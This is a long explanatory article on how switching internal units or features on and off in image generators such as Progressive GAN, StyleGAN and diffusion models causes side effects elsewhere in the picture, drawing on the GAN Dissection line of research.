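# Side effects elsewhere in the picture when internal units of an image generator are changed

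## What does it mean to switch a unit on or off in an image generator?

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, often together with a text prompt, into a picture. To do this, it computes many layers of intermediate numbers. Since 2018, researchers have been overwriting some of these numbers to see what in the picture depends on them. Setting one small group to zero makes the trees in a picture of a church shrink or vanish. Setting another group to high values at a chosen spot makes a door appear there. These changes can also affect other parts of the picture. In one published demonstration, switching on "window" units in a kitchen picture also produced reflections and distortions elsewhere in the room. Such side effects matter for image editing and for the question of whether the parts of a generator represent separate concepts at all.

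### The generator and its units

The original experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained using two networks. The generator makes pictures from random input, and the discriminator scores how closely a picture resembles the real photographs in the training set. Training uses these scores to correct the generator's weights, and only the generator is needed afterward. The photographs aren't labeled, so any distinction the generator makes internally between trees and buildings comes from the pictures alone.

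*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Progressive GAN, the design that most of the early experiments share. Its name comes from the training method, which starts with pictures of 4×4 pixels and gradually adds layers for finer detail. The finished generator also works from coarse to fine. It begins with 512 random numbers, called the latent vector, which the first layer spreads over a 4×4 grid. Later layers repeatedly copy every value into a 2×2 block, doubling the grid's width and height, and then apply two convolutions. A convolution computes each new number as a weighted sum of the numbers in a 3×3 neighbourhood of the previous layer.

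Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, took such generators apart, with a separate network for each type of scene (churches, kitchens, living rooms and so on). The version they used makes pictures of 256×256 pixels in 15 convolutional layers:

| Layers | Grid | Units in each layer | Pixels per grid position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
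| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1×1 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1×1 |

A unit, also called a neuron, is one channel of a layer. It holds one number at each position of the layer's grid, and this grid of numbers is its feature map. The fourth layer, where many of the best-known interventions take place, has 512 units with 64 values each.

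For an intervention at a given layer it helps to cut the generator in two. Write z for the latent vector, r for all the numbers at the chosen layer, and x for the picture. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r),

where h stands for the layers up to the cut and f for the layers after it. Everything in the picture passes through r, so r certainly contains the information that a tree is present. The open question, as Bau and colleagues put it, is how r encodes the tree. It might be spread over all 512 units, or it might sit in a small set U, with the other units making little difference to it.

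### Matching units to objects

The first step is to look for units whose feature maps light up where a certain object appears. Bau and colleagues enlarged a unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the value exceeded a threshold t. They then ran a segmentation network, a separate model that labels each pixel with an object class, over the generated picture. If M is the area that the unit marks and s_c(x) the area that the segmentation network assigns to class c, the score is intersection over union:

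IoU = E|M ∧ s_c(x)| / E|M ∨ s_c(x)|

The numerator is the average area that both maps cover, and the denominator is the average area that at least one covers, where E denotes the average over random pictures. The threshold is set to maximize the information that the unit's marked area gives about the class, relative to the total uncertainty in the two maps together.

A perfect match would have an IoU of 1, but real scores are far lower. One unit in the third layer of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and a unit in the fourth layer of a living-room generator matched sofas at 0.29. Bau and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.05 for a match and also required a pixel accuracy above 0.75. A "tree unit" is therefore a unit whose best match is trees, and it may also be active on other things.

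Still, the labels often match what people see. Bau and colleagues showed people the pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in one layer and asked for a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed on one word. For the other 311, people did not agree on a description. The segmentation method gave a confident label to 154 of the 201 units, and raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. The kinds of matches also vary by layer. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onward the matches were mostly to materials, edges and colours.

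### Forcing units off and on

A match is only a correlation, since the unit might accompany the object while other units cause it to appear. The second step is therefore to intervene. Researchers choose a set of units U and a set of grid positions P, overwrite the values of U at P, leave every other number in the layer unchanged, and run the remaining layers as usual.

Ablation sets the chosen values to zero:

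x_a = f(0 at U and P, everything else in r unchanged)

Insertion sets them to a fixed high value k:

x_i = f(k at U and P, everything else in r unchanged)

Setting a unit to zero makes it add nothing to the sums in the next layer. Zero is not the lowest value a unit can take, because the Progressive GAN's activation function lets weakened negative values through. In *GAN Dissection*, k is a list with one number per unit, the unit's mean value at positions where the object class is present, with more weight on positions that the object covers more fully. To insert a door, one sets the door units to the level they usually have where there are doors. In later work by the same group, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead forced each unit to its own high threshold, a level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions. Turning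 a unit "on" can therefore mean a different change in different published demonstrations, which matters when comparing how much the rest of the picture changed.

In an image generator, a lamp unit takes its value before there is a picture. Bau and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper that the unit is part of the computation that draws the lamp. This reverses the cause and effect found in a network that classifies photographs, where a lamp in the picture makes a lamp unit respond.

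To put a number on the result, Bau and colleagues used the average causal effect (ACE), a standard quantity in the statistics of causation:

ACE = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here s_c records whether class c is present at the chosen positions, and the average is taken over random pictures and positions. Suppose, with invented figures, that trees fill 30% of the sampled area when the units are forced on and 5% when they are forced off. The ACE is then 0.25. Dividing this by the share of the area that trees fill in unedited pictures, say 20%, gives 1.25. This normalisation makes rare and common classes comparable. The researchers used the whole picture as P when they evaluated ablations, and single positions sampled at random for insertions.

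The formula measures the effect on only one class, so a set of window units would have the same ACE for windows whether or not it also brightened the worktop.

### Twenty units at a time

Most demonstrations switch more than one unit. Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several units, and the matches suggest this too: 31 of the 512 units in that dining-room layer corresponded to tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 in the living-room layer to sofas. In the 2020 experiments on kitchens, one window unit, used as a simple detector, distinguished pictures with a large window from those without one 78.2% of the time. Yet the generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units can evidently produce them too.

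Researchers usually change 20 units at once. Testing every set of 20 out of 512 is impractical because there are more than 10^35 of them, so in 2018 Bau and colleagues allowed partial interventions. They gave each unit u a strength α_u between 0 and 1. Ablation multiplies the unit's value by 1 − α_u, and insertion moves the value a fraction α_u of the way toward k. The strengths start in proportion to the units' IoU scores, and an optimiser adjusts them to raise the ACE, with a penalty on their overall size to keep the set small. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest strengths and set the other strengths to zero. In 2020 they instead picked the 20 units with the highest IoU for the class. In their painting program, each item on the palette, such as "door" or "dome", stands for 20 units. A brush stroke activates those units at the positions it covers, and the eraser sets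 them to zero.

"Switching on the window unit" therefore usually means making twenty changes at once. If something unexpected happens elsewhere in the picture, any one of them may be responsible, or the effect may occur only when they are combined.

### Style channels, diffusion models and learned features

Later generators have other internal values that can be switched. In StyleGAN2, presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), the first layer starts from a grid of learned numbers that is the same for every picture. The generator uses the latent vector to compute a set of numbers, called styles, for every layer. Each style s_i scales the feature map of unit i by changing the weights w applied to it to s_i · w. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats each style as a separate control, called a style channel.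 Turning a style channel up or down changes its unit at every position, so there is no P to choose. If the visible change stays in one part of the picture, it is because the generator's other computations confine it there.

Diffusion models have dominated image generation since 2020, according to *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls GANs "no longer the frontier paradigm", though still useful for speed and fine control. A diffusion model learns to remove noise by training on real pictures with varying amounts of noise added and predicting what was added. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over a series of steps. Many recent systems use a closely related method, flow matching, which learns a straighter path from noise to picture and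 so needs fewer steps. Most systems work on a compressed version of the picture, and a text prompt guides each step. The main difference for anyone who wants to intervene is that the same network may run many times for one picture, so they have to choose which steps to change as well as the layer and the place.

Researchers who probe diffusion models now often leave single units aside and work with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, much smaller network that takes the numbers at one position of a layer and rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock:

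r ≈ s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + …, with most of the coefficients s equal to zero.

Each direction d is a feature. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 5,120 features on layers of SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model. They switch a feature on by adding a multiple of its direction at the positions inside a mask, and off by subtracting it. They describe this as similar to the procedure in *GAN Dissection*, with features in place of neurons. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do much the same in diffusion transformers, adding one direction inside a mask at every step while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. A unit is a direction with a single non-zero entry. An SAE feature usually changes many units together, in proportions learned in training. But SAEs are trained only to reconstruct accurately and sparsely, as *Residualized Temporal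 Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, so a feature is not guaranteed to match what a person would call a concept.

### Two senses of "local"

A "local" edit can mean one that changes only one place in the picture or one that changes only one concept. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman call the first "localized" and the second "disentangled", but much writing on the subject does not keep the two meanings separate.

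In an experiment from the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, at every position of the fourth layer, in 10,000 random church pictures. The area of trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed as they were, apart from walls and windows that came into view where trees had hidden them. This intervention is rather local in concept, since it mainly affects trees, but not at all local in place, since trees anywhere in the picture can shrink.

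A change can also stay in one place but affect two things, as when someone inserts a door and the bricks right around it change colour. Four terms help describe such cases. The edit region is the part of the picture that the person meant to change. A side effect is any unintended change, inside or outside that region, so the recoloured bricks count. A non-local effect is a side effect outside the edit region, such as a new reflection on the far side of the kitchen. Entanglement means that changing one property through the network also changes another, whether inside or outside the edit region.

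## What changes outside the edited area?

The kitchen demonstration comes from a talk by David Bau, the lead author of *GAN Dissection* and then a PhD student at MIT. In the slides for the talk, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau starts with a picture called "My Kitchen Photo" and activates window units in a generator he has fitted to it. The next slide, headed "Non-local editing effects", shows the original photograph, the edit area and the edited result, with the labels "window", "reflections" and "distortions". The *Advances in Image Manipulation* workshop (AIM 2020) listed Bau as an invited speaker for 28 August 2020.

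The three labels are thin evidence because they record only the reflections and distortions Bau noticed after one edit to one photograph. The slide has no measurement of how much of the picture changed and no second photograph for comparison. There is more evidence for the reflections elsewhere. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), by Bau, Liu and colleagues, describes them as a regular pattern in a kitchen generator, where adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* makes the same observation about windows added to a room. The distortions are harder to interpret because Bau had altered the generator itself before he changed the window units.

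### Editing a real photograph

A generator turns a code into a picture and has no input for photographs. Anyone who wants to edit a photograph this way must first find a code that reproduces it. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, a paper first presented in 2019, do this by searching for the code z that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

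‖x − G(z)‖₁ + 10 · Σ (1/M_i) ‖F_i(x) − F_i(G(z))‖₁

Here x is the photograph and G(z) is the generator's picture. The first term adds up the differences between their pixels. The second term compares the layer outputs for the two pictures in VGG, a network trained to classify photographs, where F_i is the output of layer i and M_i is the number of values in it. The second term stays small when the shapes and textures match, even if they sit a pixel or two off. A separate network makes a first guess at the code z, and gradient descent improves it.

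The search works almost perfectly on pictures the generator made itself. The correlation between the recovered and true values at the fourth layer is above 99.9%, and the reconstructed picture looks identical to the original. Photographs are much harder because they contain things the generator can't draw. For example, a generator trained on churches leaves out people and cars. On Bau's slides, the labels on the reconstructed kitchen list missing objects, including a microwave, lamp, stove, window and plug. Zhu (2022), in *Image Editing with Optimization (part II)*, a lecture by a co-author of the method, uses the same pair of pictures as a spot-the-difference puzzle.

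The edit itself happens at the fourth layer, on the grid of 8×8 positions and 512 units. With r for the numbers at that layer, Bau and colleagues compute the edited numbers r_e as

r_e = (1 − α) ⊙ r + α ⊙ (s · p)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies numbers in matching places. The mask α selects the units for the chosen class at the positions the user has painted. In the simplest case, α is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so the formula replaces the old value with s · p where α is 1 and keeps it where α is 0. The list p holds each unit's average activation for the class over all images, and s sets the strength. Setting s to zero removes the class (an ablation), and a positive s inserts it. In the editing program, the user sets the strength to low, medium or high.

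Suppose a user paints a window three positions wide and two high, and "window" corresponds to 20 units. The edit overwrites 6 × 20 = 120 of the 32,768 numbers in r. The painted positions cover 96×64 pixels in the finished picture. If a tabletop on the other side of the room also changes, the later layers must have carried the effect there from those 120 numbers, because the rest of r is unchanged.

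### Fitting the generator to one picture

An edited picture with a new window is of little use if other parts of the kitchen, such as the microwave, are missing. Bau and colleagues therefore adjust the generator's later layers, which handle fine detail, until the output matches the photograph. They do this in two ways, and the difference affects what we can conclude from the kitchen slide.

The quick way is to change the weights once, when the user uploads the photograph. The program adjusts the weights of the generator's later layers to make f_w(r) ≈ x, where f_w is those layers with the new weights, r is their input, and x is the whole unedited photograph. It can then apply any edit to r and show a preview immediately.

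The slow way is to run a new optimisation after every edit, which takes up to 30 seconds. It leaves the original weights alone. A small extra network instead produces a grid of corrections δ_i for each later layer, and the layer's output is multiplied by 1 + δ_i. Write f′ for the layers with these corrections in place. The optimisation tries to minimise

L_match = ‖(f′(r_e) − x) ⊙ (1 − mask)‖₁

plus a penalty of 0.1 times the summed squares of the corrections. The mask is 1 inside the user's brush strokes and 0 outside them, so L_match adds up every difference from the photograph outside the painted area and ignores everything within it. The new window can look however the edited units make it look, while the rest of the kitchen has to match the original.

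In the slides, Bau optimises the code and the weights first and activates the window units afterwards. That order fits the quick version, although the slide with the labels says only "adapted network". If so, the comparison on the slide mixes two differences:

f_w(r_e) − x = [f_w(r_e) − f_w(r)] + [f_w(r) − x]

The difference between the edited result and the original photograph is the sum of two parts. One is the change caused by turning on the window units. The other is the error left over from fitting the generator to the photograph, which was present before the edit. To isolate the effect of the units, one would have to compare the edited result with the fitted generator's unedited output.

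Even that comparison would have a problem, because fitting also changes how the generator responds to edits. Bau and colleagues found that changing the weights of the fine-detail layers to match one photograph causes overfitting, so that small changes to the code produce unrealistic artifacts. In the quick version they saw fine-grained mismatches with the photograph and wrong colours near the edited region. This illustrates the heading of one of Zhu's lecture slides, "Reconstruction ≠ Editing". The kitchen's distortions may well come from forcing a generator to fit a single photograph, in which case they are weak evidence of what window units normally do. The reflections can't be explained this way, since Bau, Liu and colleagues also got them from a kitchen generator not fitted to a photograph.

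The slow version, by contrast, can hide side effects, because its optimisation pushes every pixel outside the mask back toward the photograph. It suppresses a plausible reflection on the worktop as strongly as a warped cupboard door. If the background looks untouched, the window units may have affected nothing else, or the optimisation may have removed their other effects. The match to the photograph is also inexact. On an unedited picture, 1,000 optimisation steps reach an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of seven or eight brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. With 100 steps, the ratio is 24.6 decibels, or an error of about 15 levels.

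### What people preferred

Bau and colleagues recruited 206 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the slow version with its alternatives. They used 20 edited images and collected 1,200 comparisons for each method. Workers saw the real photograph and an example of the object to insert, then chose the more realistic of two insertions. The first four methods in the table paste the generated object into the original photograph with conventional blending techniques, while the last two use only the generator.

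| Alternative to the slow version | How often workers preferred it |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Original generator, no fitting | 37.4% |
| Quick version, weights fitted once | 33.1% |

The slow version beat every alternative, but its lead over Laplacian blending is small. If the 1,200 choices were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, which puts Laplacian blending's 47.2% only two standard errors below an even split. The real uncertainty is larger because all the choices concern the same 20 images.

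The quick version did worse against the slow one than the unfitted generator did, even though it reproduces the photograph much better. The example that workers saw came from the unfitted generator, and the researchers note that this may have raised that generator's score. Still, the result is consistent with their warning about overfitting.

The study is weak evidence about side effects in particular. Workers judged whether an inserted object looked realistic, which they could do without checking the rest of the picture. Blending methods also have a built-in advantage outside the edited area, because they take most of the picture directly from the photograph.

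### Chairs that leave their legs behind

Removing an object can also leave traces of it behind. In one example, a user of the photo-editing program tries to delete all the chairs from a room. The program sets the chair units to zero and the chairs shrink, but distorted shapes like chair legs remain. Bau and colleagues present this as a failure of their method and attribute it to the generator's code being "not fully disentangled". They add that inserting or removing one object may also affect unrelated objects, but the example they illustrate shows a problem with the chairs themselves.

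In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ablated sets of 20 units in a generator of conference rooms. This could remove most of the area filled by people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only got smaller and sparser and rarely disappeared. The researchers guessed that the generator never learned to draw a conference room without tables and chairs because nearly all those in the training photographs have them. Windows fit this explanation, since they were easy to remove from conference rooms but about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some bedrooms the windows only became fewer or smaller, and in others a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced them.

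One might hope to fix an incomplete removal by switching off more units. Bau, Liu and colleagues tried this on a church generator, a StyleGAN2 model that sometimes printed text over its pictures, like the watermarks on stock photographs. They marked the text in ten pictures, found the 60 units that correlated with it most strongly, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

| Intervention | Watermarks in the middle | Text at the bottom |
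|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |

Turning off the first 30 units removed all of the text in the middle and most of the text at the bottom. Turning off another 30 removed only two more cases, and the churches themselves began to change. Bau and colleagues use this to argue for a different technique, a small change to the weights of one layer, which removed all the text in the same test. When units are turned off, removing the last remnants of a target can change other parts of the picture. The units that correlate most weakly with the target contribute least to its removal, and they may also affect other things.

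### Two cleaner cases

The tree removal described earlier, which cut the area of trees by more than half and left the buildings alone, is the best-known success. Bau and colleagues add that the pictures looked about as realistic as before. The evidence is stronger for the trees than for the rest of the picture, because the researchers measured the trees with a segmentation network but described the buildings in words, based on examples. They could have missed a small shift in the colour of the brickwork.

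The intervention also added walls and windows where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden part of the building, in more detail than the finished picture needed, and that the tree units had kept it from view. The intervention left the other 492 units in the layer unchanged, so they could have held that information. But the pictures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the later layers fill the gap with whatever usually appears next to the visible wall, much as a photo-retouching program would. We can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two happened.

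The second case, from *GAN Dissection*, concerns units associated with the obvious flaws in some Progressive GAN pictures. For each unit, Bau and colleagues viewed the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most strongly, and flagged the unit if those pictures had visible flaws. In about ten minutes, they found 20 such "artifact" units among the 512 in the fourth layer. They then set all 20 to zero.

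To measure the result they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. A classification network called Inception converts every picture into a list of features. For each set, one computes the average feature list μ and the matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The score is then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

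where 1 stands for the real pictures, 2 for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Two sets with the same averages and the same variation score zero, and a lower score is better.

| | FID | Preferred to the original by people |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units set to zero | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units set to zero | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison used 50,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated pictures. The researchers chose generated pictures in which the artifact units were highly active, so the improvement applies to the generator's bad pictures and would be smaller for a typical one. For those bad pictures the effect is large, and it is more convincing because switching off 20 random units did not produce the same improvement. A more automatic search, which ranked units by the FID of the pictures that activate them most,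 found ten of the same 20 units.

Bau and colleagues also write that the flawless parts of the pictures stayed the same. FID can't be used to confirm this because it compares whole sets of pictures. If an intervention turned every blue sofa red and every red sofa blue, the score might hardly change. Likewise, the 43.17 for random units means only that the pictures, taken together, were no less realistic than before. Removing those units may still have changed individual pictures.

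### Five kinds of side effect

Researchers don't appear to have a standard classification for these side effects. Some have named types of entanglement, but those cover only some of the effects, and papers mostly describe side effects case by case. The five kinds below are an informal grouping of the published cases, each with a question to help recognise it.

| Kind | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
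| Consequence that fits the scene | A tabletop gains a reflection when a window appears | In unedited pictures, does this change usually go with the object? |
| Replacement content | A painting appears where a window was | Is there a new object of another class in the old one's place? |
| Incomplete removal | Chair legs remain, or text at the bottom of a picture | Can one still recognise parts of the target where it used to be? |
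| Distortion | A straight edge turns wavy | Does the area look wrong to someone who hasn't seen the original? |
| Unrelated change | The cupboards turn from white to brown when a window appears | Does the area look normal, but differ in a way that has no usual connection with the edit? |

The wavy edge and the brown cupboards are invented examples. The others come from the experiments above.

Replacement content and remnants are by definition where the object used to be, so they are normally inside the edit region. The other three kinds of change can occur anywhere, so the main task outside the edit region is to tell an appropriate consequence from a distortion or an unrelated change. The kitchen slide has labels for appropriate consequences and distortions, but none that clearly marks an unrelated change.

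Some cases pass more than one test. The leftover chair legs are recognisable as parts of chairs but misshapen, so they count as both incomplete removal and distortion. The walls behind the trees are harder to classify because they are new content in the old object's place, like the painting, but most people would call them a fitting consequence. A reasonable way to decide is to compare the new area with its surroundings. If it continues a surface that was already visible on either side, it counts as uncovered background, and if it introduces an object with edges of its own, it counts as a replacement. A window that appears in a wall behind a tree could still be argued either way.

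Distortion is the easiest kind of change to notice and perhaps the hardest to explain. In an edited photograph, it can come from fitting the generator to the photograph (see the two brackets above). It can also come from the size of the intervention, which is not faithful if the forced values put the later layers in a state that no ordinary picture would produce. A generated picture avoids the first problem because the same unmodified network makes the picture before and after the edit. One can then lower s step by step and see whether the distortion fades before the new window does.

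An unrelated change is the most difficult to establish because it looks normal. Suppose a kitchen worktop becomes lighter after someone inserts a window. The cause might be daylight, or the window units might also affect worktop colour for no visual reason, and a single picture can't show which. Unedited pictures from the same generator can help separate the two. If kitchens with large windows tend to have lighter worktops anyway, the change fits the scene, at least as the generator draws scenes. Another useful test is to repeat the edit in many kitchens and compare the results with those from inserting the same number of randomly chosen units at the same spot. If worktops lighten with the window units but not with the random ones, the effect is specific to the window units. If they lighten with both, the more likely cause is the disturbance from forcing 20 values at once, regardless of which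 units are used.

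## How can a change at one position reach other parts of the picture?

In a Progressive GAN, only the convolutions and the doubling of the grid between them can carry an edit from one position to another. Every other step works on one position at a time, including pixel normalisation, which divides the unit values at a position by their root mean square. We can therefore calculate how far an edit can reach. Later generators have other mechanisms, some of which act on the whole picture at once.

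### Convolution and upsampling

The full Progressive GAN by Karras and colleagues has two 3×3 convolutions at each resolution and a 1×1 convolution at the end. The 256×256 version that Bau and colleagues studied has the same pattern in its 15 layers.

Suppose someone edits a single cell at the fourth layer, where the grid is 8×8. That cell nominally covers 32×32 pixels of the finished picture. Doubling the grid to 16×16 turns it into a block two cells wide. Each 3×3 convolution then lets the edit spread by one cell in every direction, so after two convolutions the block is six cells wide. The same thing happens at each later resolution:

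| Grid | Width of the edit after doubling | Width after two convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 2 cells | 6 cells |
| 32×32 | 12 | 16 |
| 64×64 | 32 | 36 |
| 128×128 | 72 | 76 |
| 256×256 | 152 | 156 |

The final 1×1 convolution combines the units at each pixel into red, green and blue without spreading the change to neighboring pixels. The edit can therefore affect a square 156 pixels wide, extending 62 pixels beyond each side of the nominal 32-pixel square, and pixels outside this area do not change.

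A change can still have effects far from its position. A cell near the middle can influence up to 37% of the picture's area. The window in the earlier example, three cells wide and two high, can affect an area of 220×188 pixels, or 63% of the picture. But if that window touches the top edge, its influence ends 126 pixels down, so nothing in the lower half can change.

How far an edit can spread also depends on the layer. An edit at the second layer can reach 126 pixels beyond its cell, while one at the sixth can reach 30 and one at the eighth only 14. Editing a later layer would confine the effects better, but the units that match objects are mostly in the middle layers.

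A more distant change needs a different explanation. The person may have edited a wider area, or changed a unit at every position, as in the tree removal. Or the program may have re-optimised the generator after the edit, as the slow version of the photo editor does. The quick version sets its weights before the edit, so the 62-pixel limit applies to it. Any difference from the original photograph beyond that limit must come from fitting the generator to the photograph, not from the window units. Checking how far distortions are from the edit would be a simple way to identify the cause of some of them in a comparison like the one on the kitchen slide.

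This limit is the farthest a change can reach, and the visible effect may stop short of it. If every convolution in a generator averaged its 3×3 neighbourhood, the edit would reach the outermost pixels only through the outermost weight of ten successive convolutions. Each would cut the change to a third, so less than a fifty-thousandth of it would arrive, far too little to see. Trained weights are not equal, so the change can fade more slowly or more quickly than this, but the network probably has to strengthen the signal along the way for a change near the limit to be visible.

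The layers also receive some information about position in the picture. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) reports that generators pick up absolute positions from the picture's borders, from per-pixel noise where the design includes it, and from traces left by upsampling. After a simple doubling of resolution, for example, later layers can process odd and even cells differently. In the generators examined, coarse layers mainly determined whether a finer detail appeared, and much of the detail then stayed at fixed pixel coordinates. The same units may therefore produce somewhat different details at two positions with similar surroundings. This doesn't make an edit reach further, because the edit doesn't change the borders or the grid.

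### How an edit grows stronger

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues measured how an edit changes as it passes through the generator. They inserted the 20 door units at single positions of the fourth layer and recorded how the units in every later layer changed. To make strong and weak units comparable, they divided each unit's change by that unit's average absolute value, then averaged the results within each layer.

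The average effect grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12, on the 128×128 grid. Door units inserted near a building had a stronger effect on layer 14 than the same units inserted near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the work, reports the same result and concludes that later layers can suppress a door that doesn't suit its surroundings.

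Some of the growth comes from the edit spreading to more numbers. The edit overwrites 20 of 32,768 numbers at the fourth layer, but by layer 12 it can affect every unit at up to 35% of the positions. The average change can therefore rise without any single unit changing more strongly than the door units did. Comparing places gives better evidence of amplification, because the edit can reach nearly the same number of positions whether the door is on a wall or in a tree. The comparison is less reliable for the sky, which often touches the edge of the picture, where there are fewer positions for the edit to reach.

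One reason for the difference between places is the activation function. The Progressive GAN's leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Suppose the door units add 2 to the sum that a unit in the next layer receives. If the surroundings had brought that sum to 1, it rises to 3, and the unit's output also rises by 2. If they had brought it to −3, it rises to −1, and the output rises by only 0.4. After just one layer, the same edit is five times as strong in the first place as in the second. It is unknown whether this accounts for the missing doors. Bau and colleagues list how later layers suppress the signal among the questions they couldn't answer.

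The experiment is also limited as evidence about side effects because the published heat map shows how much an insertion at each position changes layer 14 overall, but not where in the picture those changes occur. A strong response to a window could be confined to the window or include a reflection some distance away.

### Style channels

StyleGAN models have controls that act on every position directly. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the first of these models, in which each unit has two style numbers per picture. The generator multiplies the unit's whole feature map by one number and adds the other to it. Karras and colleagues explain that this lets a style control pose, lighting or background coherently. The generator also receives random noise that differs from pixel to pixel. When the researchers generated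 the same face with 100 different sets of noise, individual hairs moved but the pose and identity stayed the same.

Changing a style channel often visibly alters only one region of the picture, which needs explaining. A StyleGAN2 model trained on faces has 6,048 style channels that scale feature maps, and Wu and colleagues found that 1,871 of them consistently acted on one region. Most of these controlled clothes or hair. A car generator had 913 such channels, mainly for windows and wheels, and a bedroom generator had 421.

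Changing a unit's style multiplies its values, which partly explains why the effect can stay local. If a unit has the values (0, 0, 4, 0) at four positions, doubling its style gives (0, 0, 8, 0), and the three inactive positions stay at zero. A unit that is active only on hair can therefore have a strong effect on hair and almost none elsewhere. Setting the unit to 8 everywhere, by contrast, would change all four positions.

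The count of 1,871 depends on how Wu and colleagues defined a local effect. For each of 1,000 pictures, they calculated how sensitive each part of the picture was to a small change in the channel. They then compared the most sensitive area with regions such as the hair, setting the cut-off each time so that the area and the region were exactly the same size. A channel counted as local if the same region matched best in most pictures and at least twice as often as any other. This test finds where a channel has its strongest effect but doesn't measure weaker effects elsewhere. The researchers report no visible changes in other regions in their examples, which is evidence against larger side effects but doesn't rule out small shifts in colour or brightness.

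StyleGAN2 has another 3,040 style channels in the layers that convert units into colours at each resolution. Wu and colleagues found that changing any of these affected the picture as a whole.

### Normalisation over the whole feature map

The first StyleGAN also has a mechanism that can turn an edit at one position into a change everywhere. Before it applies the styles, it normalises each feature map separately:

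AdaIN(x_i) = y_s,i · (x_i − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) + y_b,i

Here x_i is the feature map of unit i, and y_s,i and y_b,i are its two style numbers. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are calculated over all positions of the map, so each output value depends on every position.

Suppose a map has four positions with the values (1, 1, 3, 3). The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalisation gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). If an edit sets the last value to 11, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 4.12, and normalisation gives roughly (−0.73, −0.73, −0.24, 1.70). The third value was not edited, but its normalised value has fallen from 1 to −0.24. The difference between the second and third positions has also shrunk from 2 to about 0.49, so the contrast in the unedited part is much weaker.

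An insertion at one cell of such a generator can affect the entire picture by the next normalisation, so the 62-pixel limit does not apply. Because normalisation resets the mean and spread of every map, it also limits each style to one convolution before the next style replaces it.

The best evidence that this matters in practice is a flaw in StyleGAN's pictures. The StyleGAN2 paper by Karras and colleagues describes blobs resembling water droplets in most of them. Even when a droplet was hard to see in the finished picture, it was present in all the generator's feature maps from about the 64×64 grid onward, and it grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to detect such a regular fault, and training should have removed it.

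Karras and colleagues suggest that the droplets let the generator control how strong one map is relative to another, information that is lost when every map is normalised separately. The generator divides each map by its standard deviation, which a very high spike in a small area can dominate. Suppose a spike covers 16 of the 16,384 positions in a 128×128 map and is 100 times as high as the map's normal variation. The standard deviation then more than triples, and the values in the rest of the map shrink to about 30% of what they would have been without the spike. By adjusting the spike, the generator can set the strength of the face, though the spike leaves a small blemish in the background.

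Two findings support this explanation. The droplets disappeared completely when the researchers removed the normalisation. In rare cases, perhaps one picture in a thousand, the droplet failed to form and the whole picture was badly corrupted. In the published example, the facial features come out too strong on the 128×128 grid and overshoot on the next grid, and then several new droplets appear. This is what one would expect if the droplet regulated the rest of the face, but a comparison of only two pictures doesn't prove that the missing droplet caused the damage.

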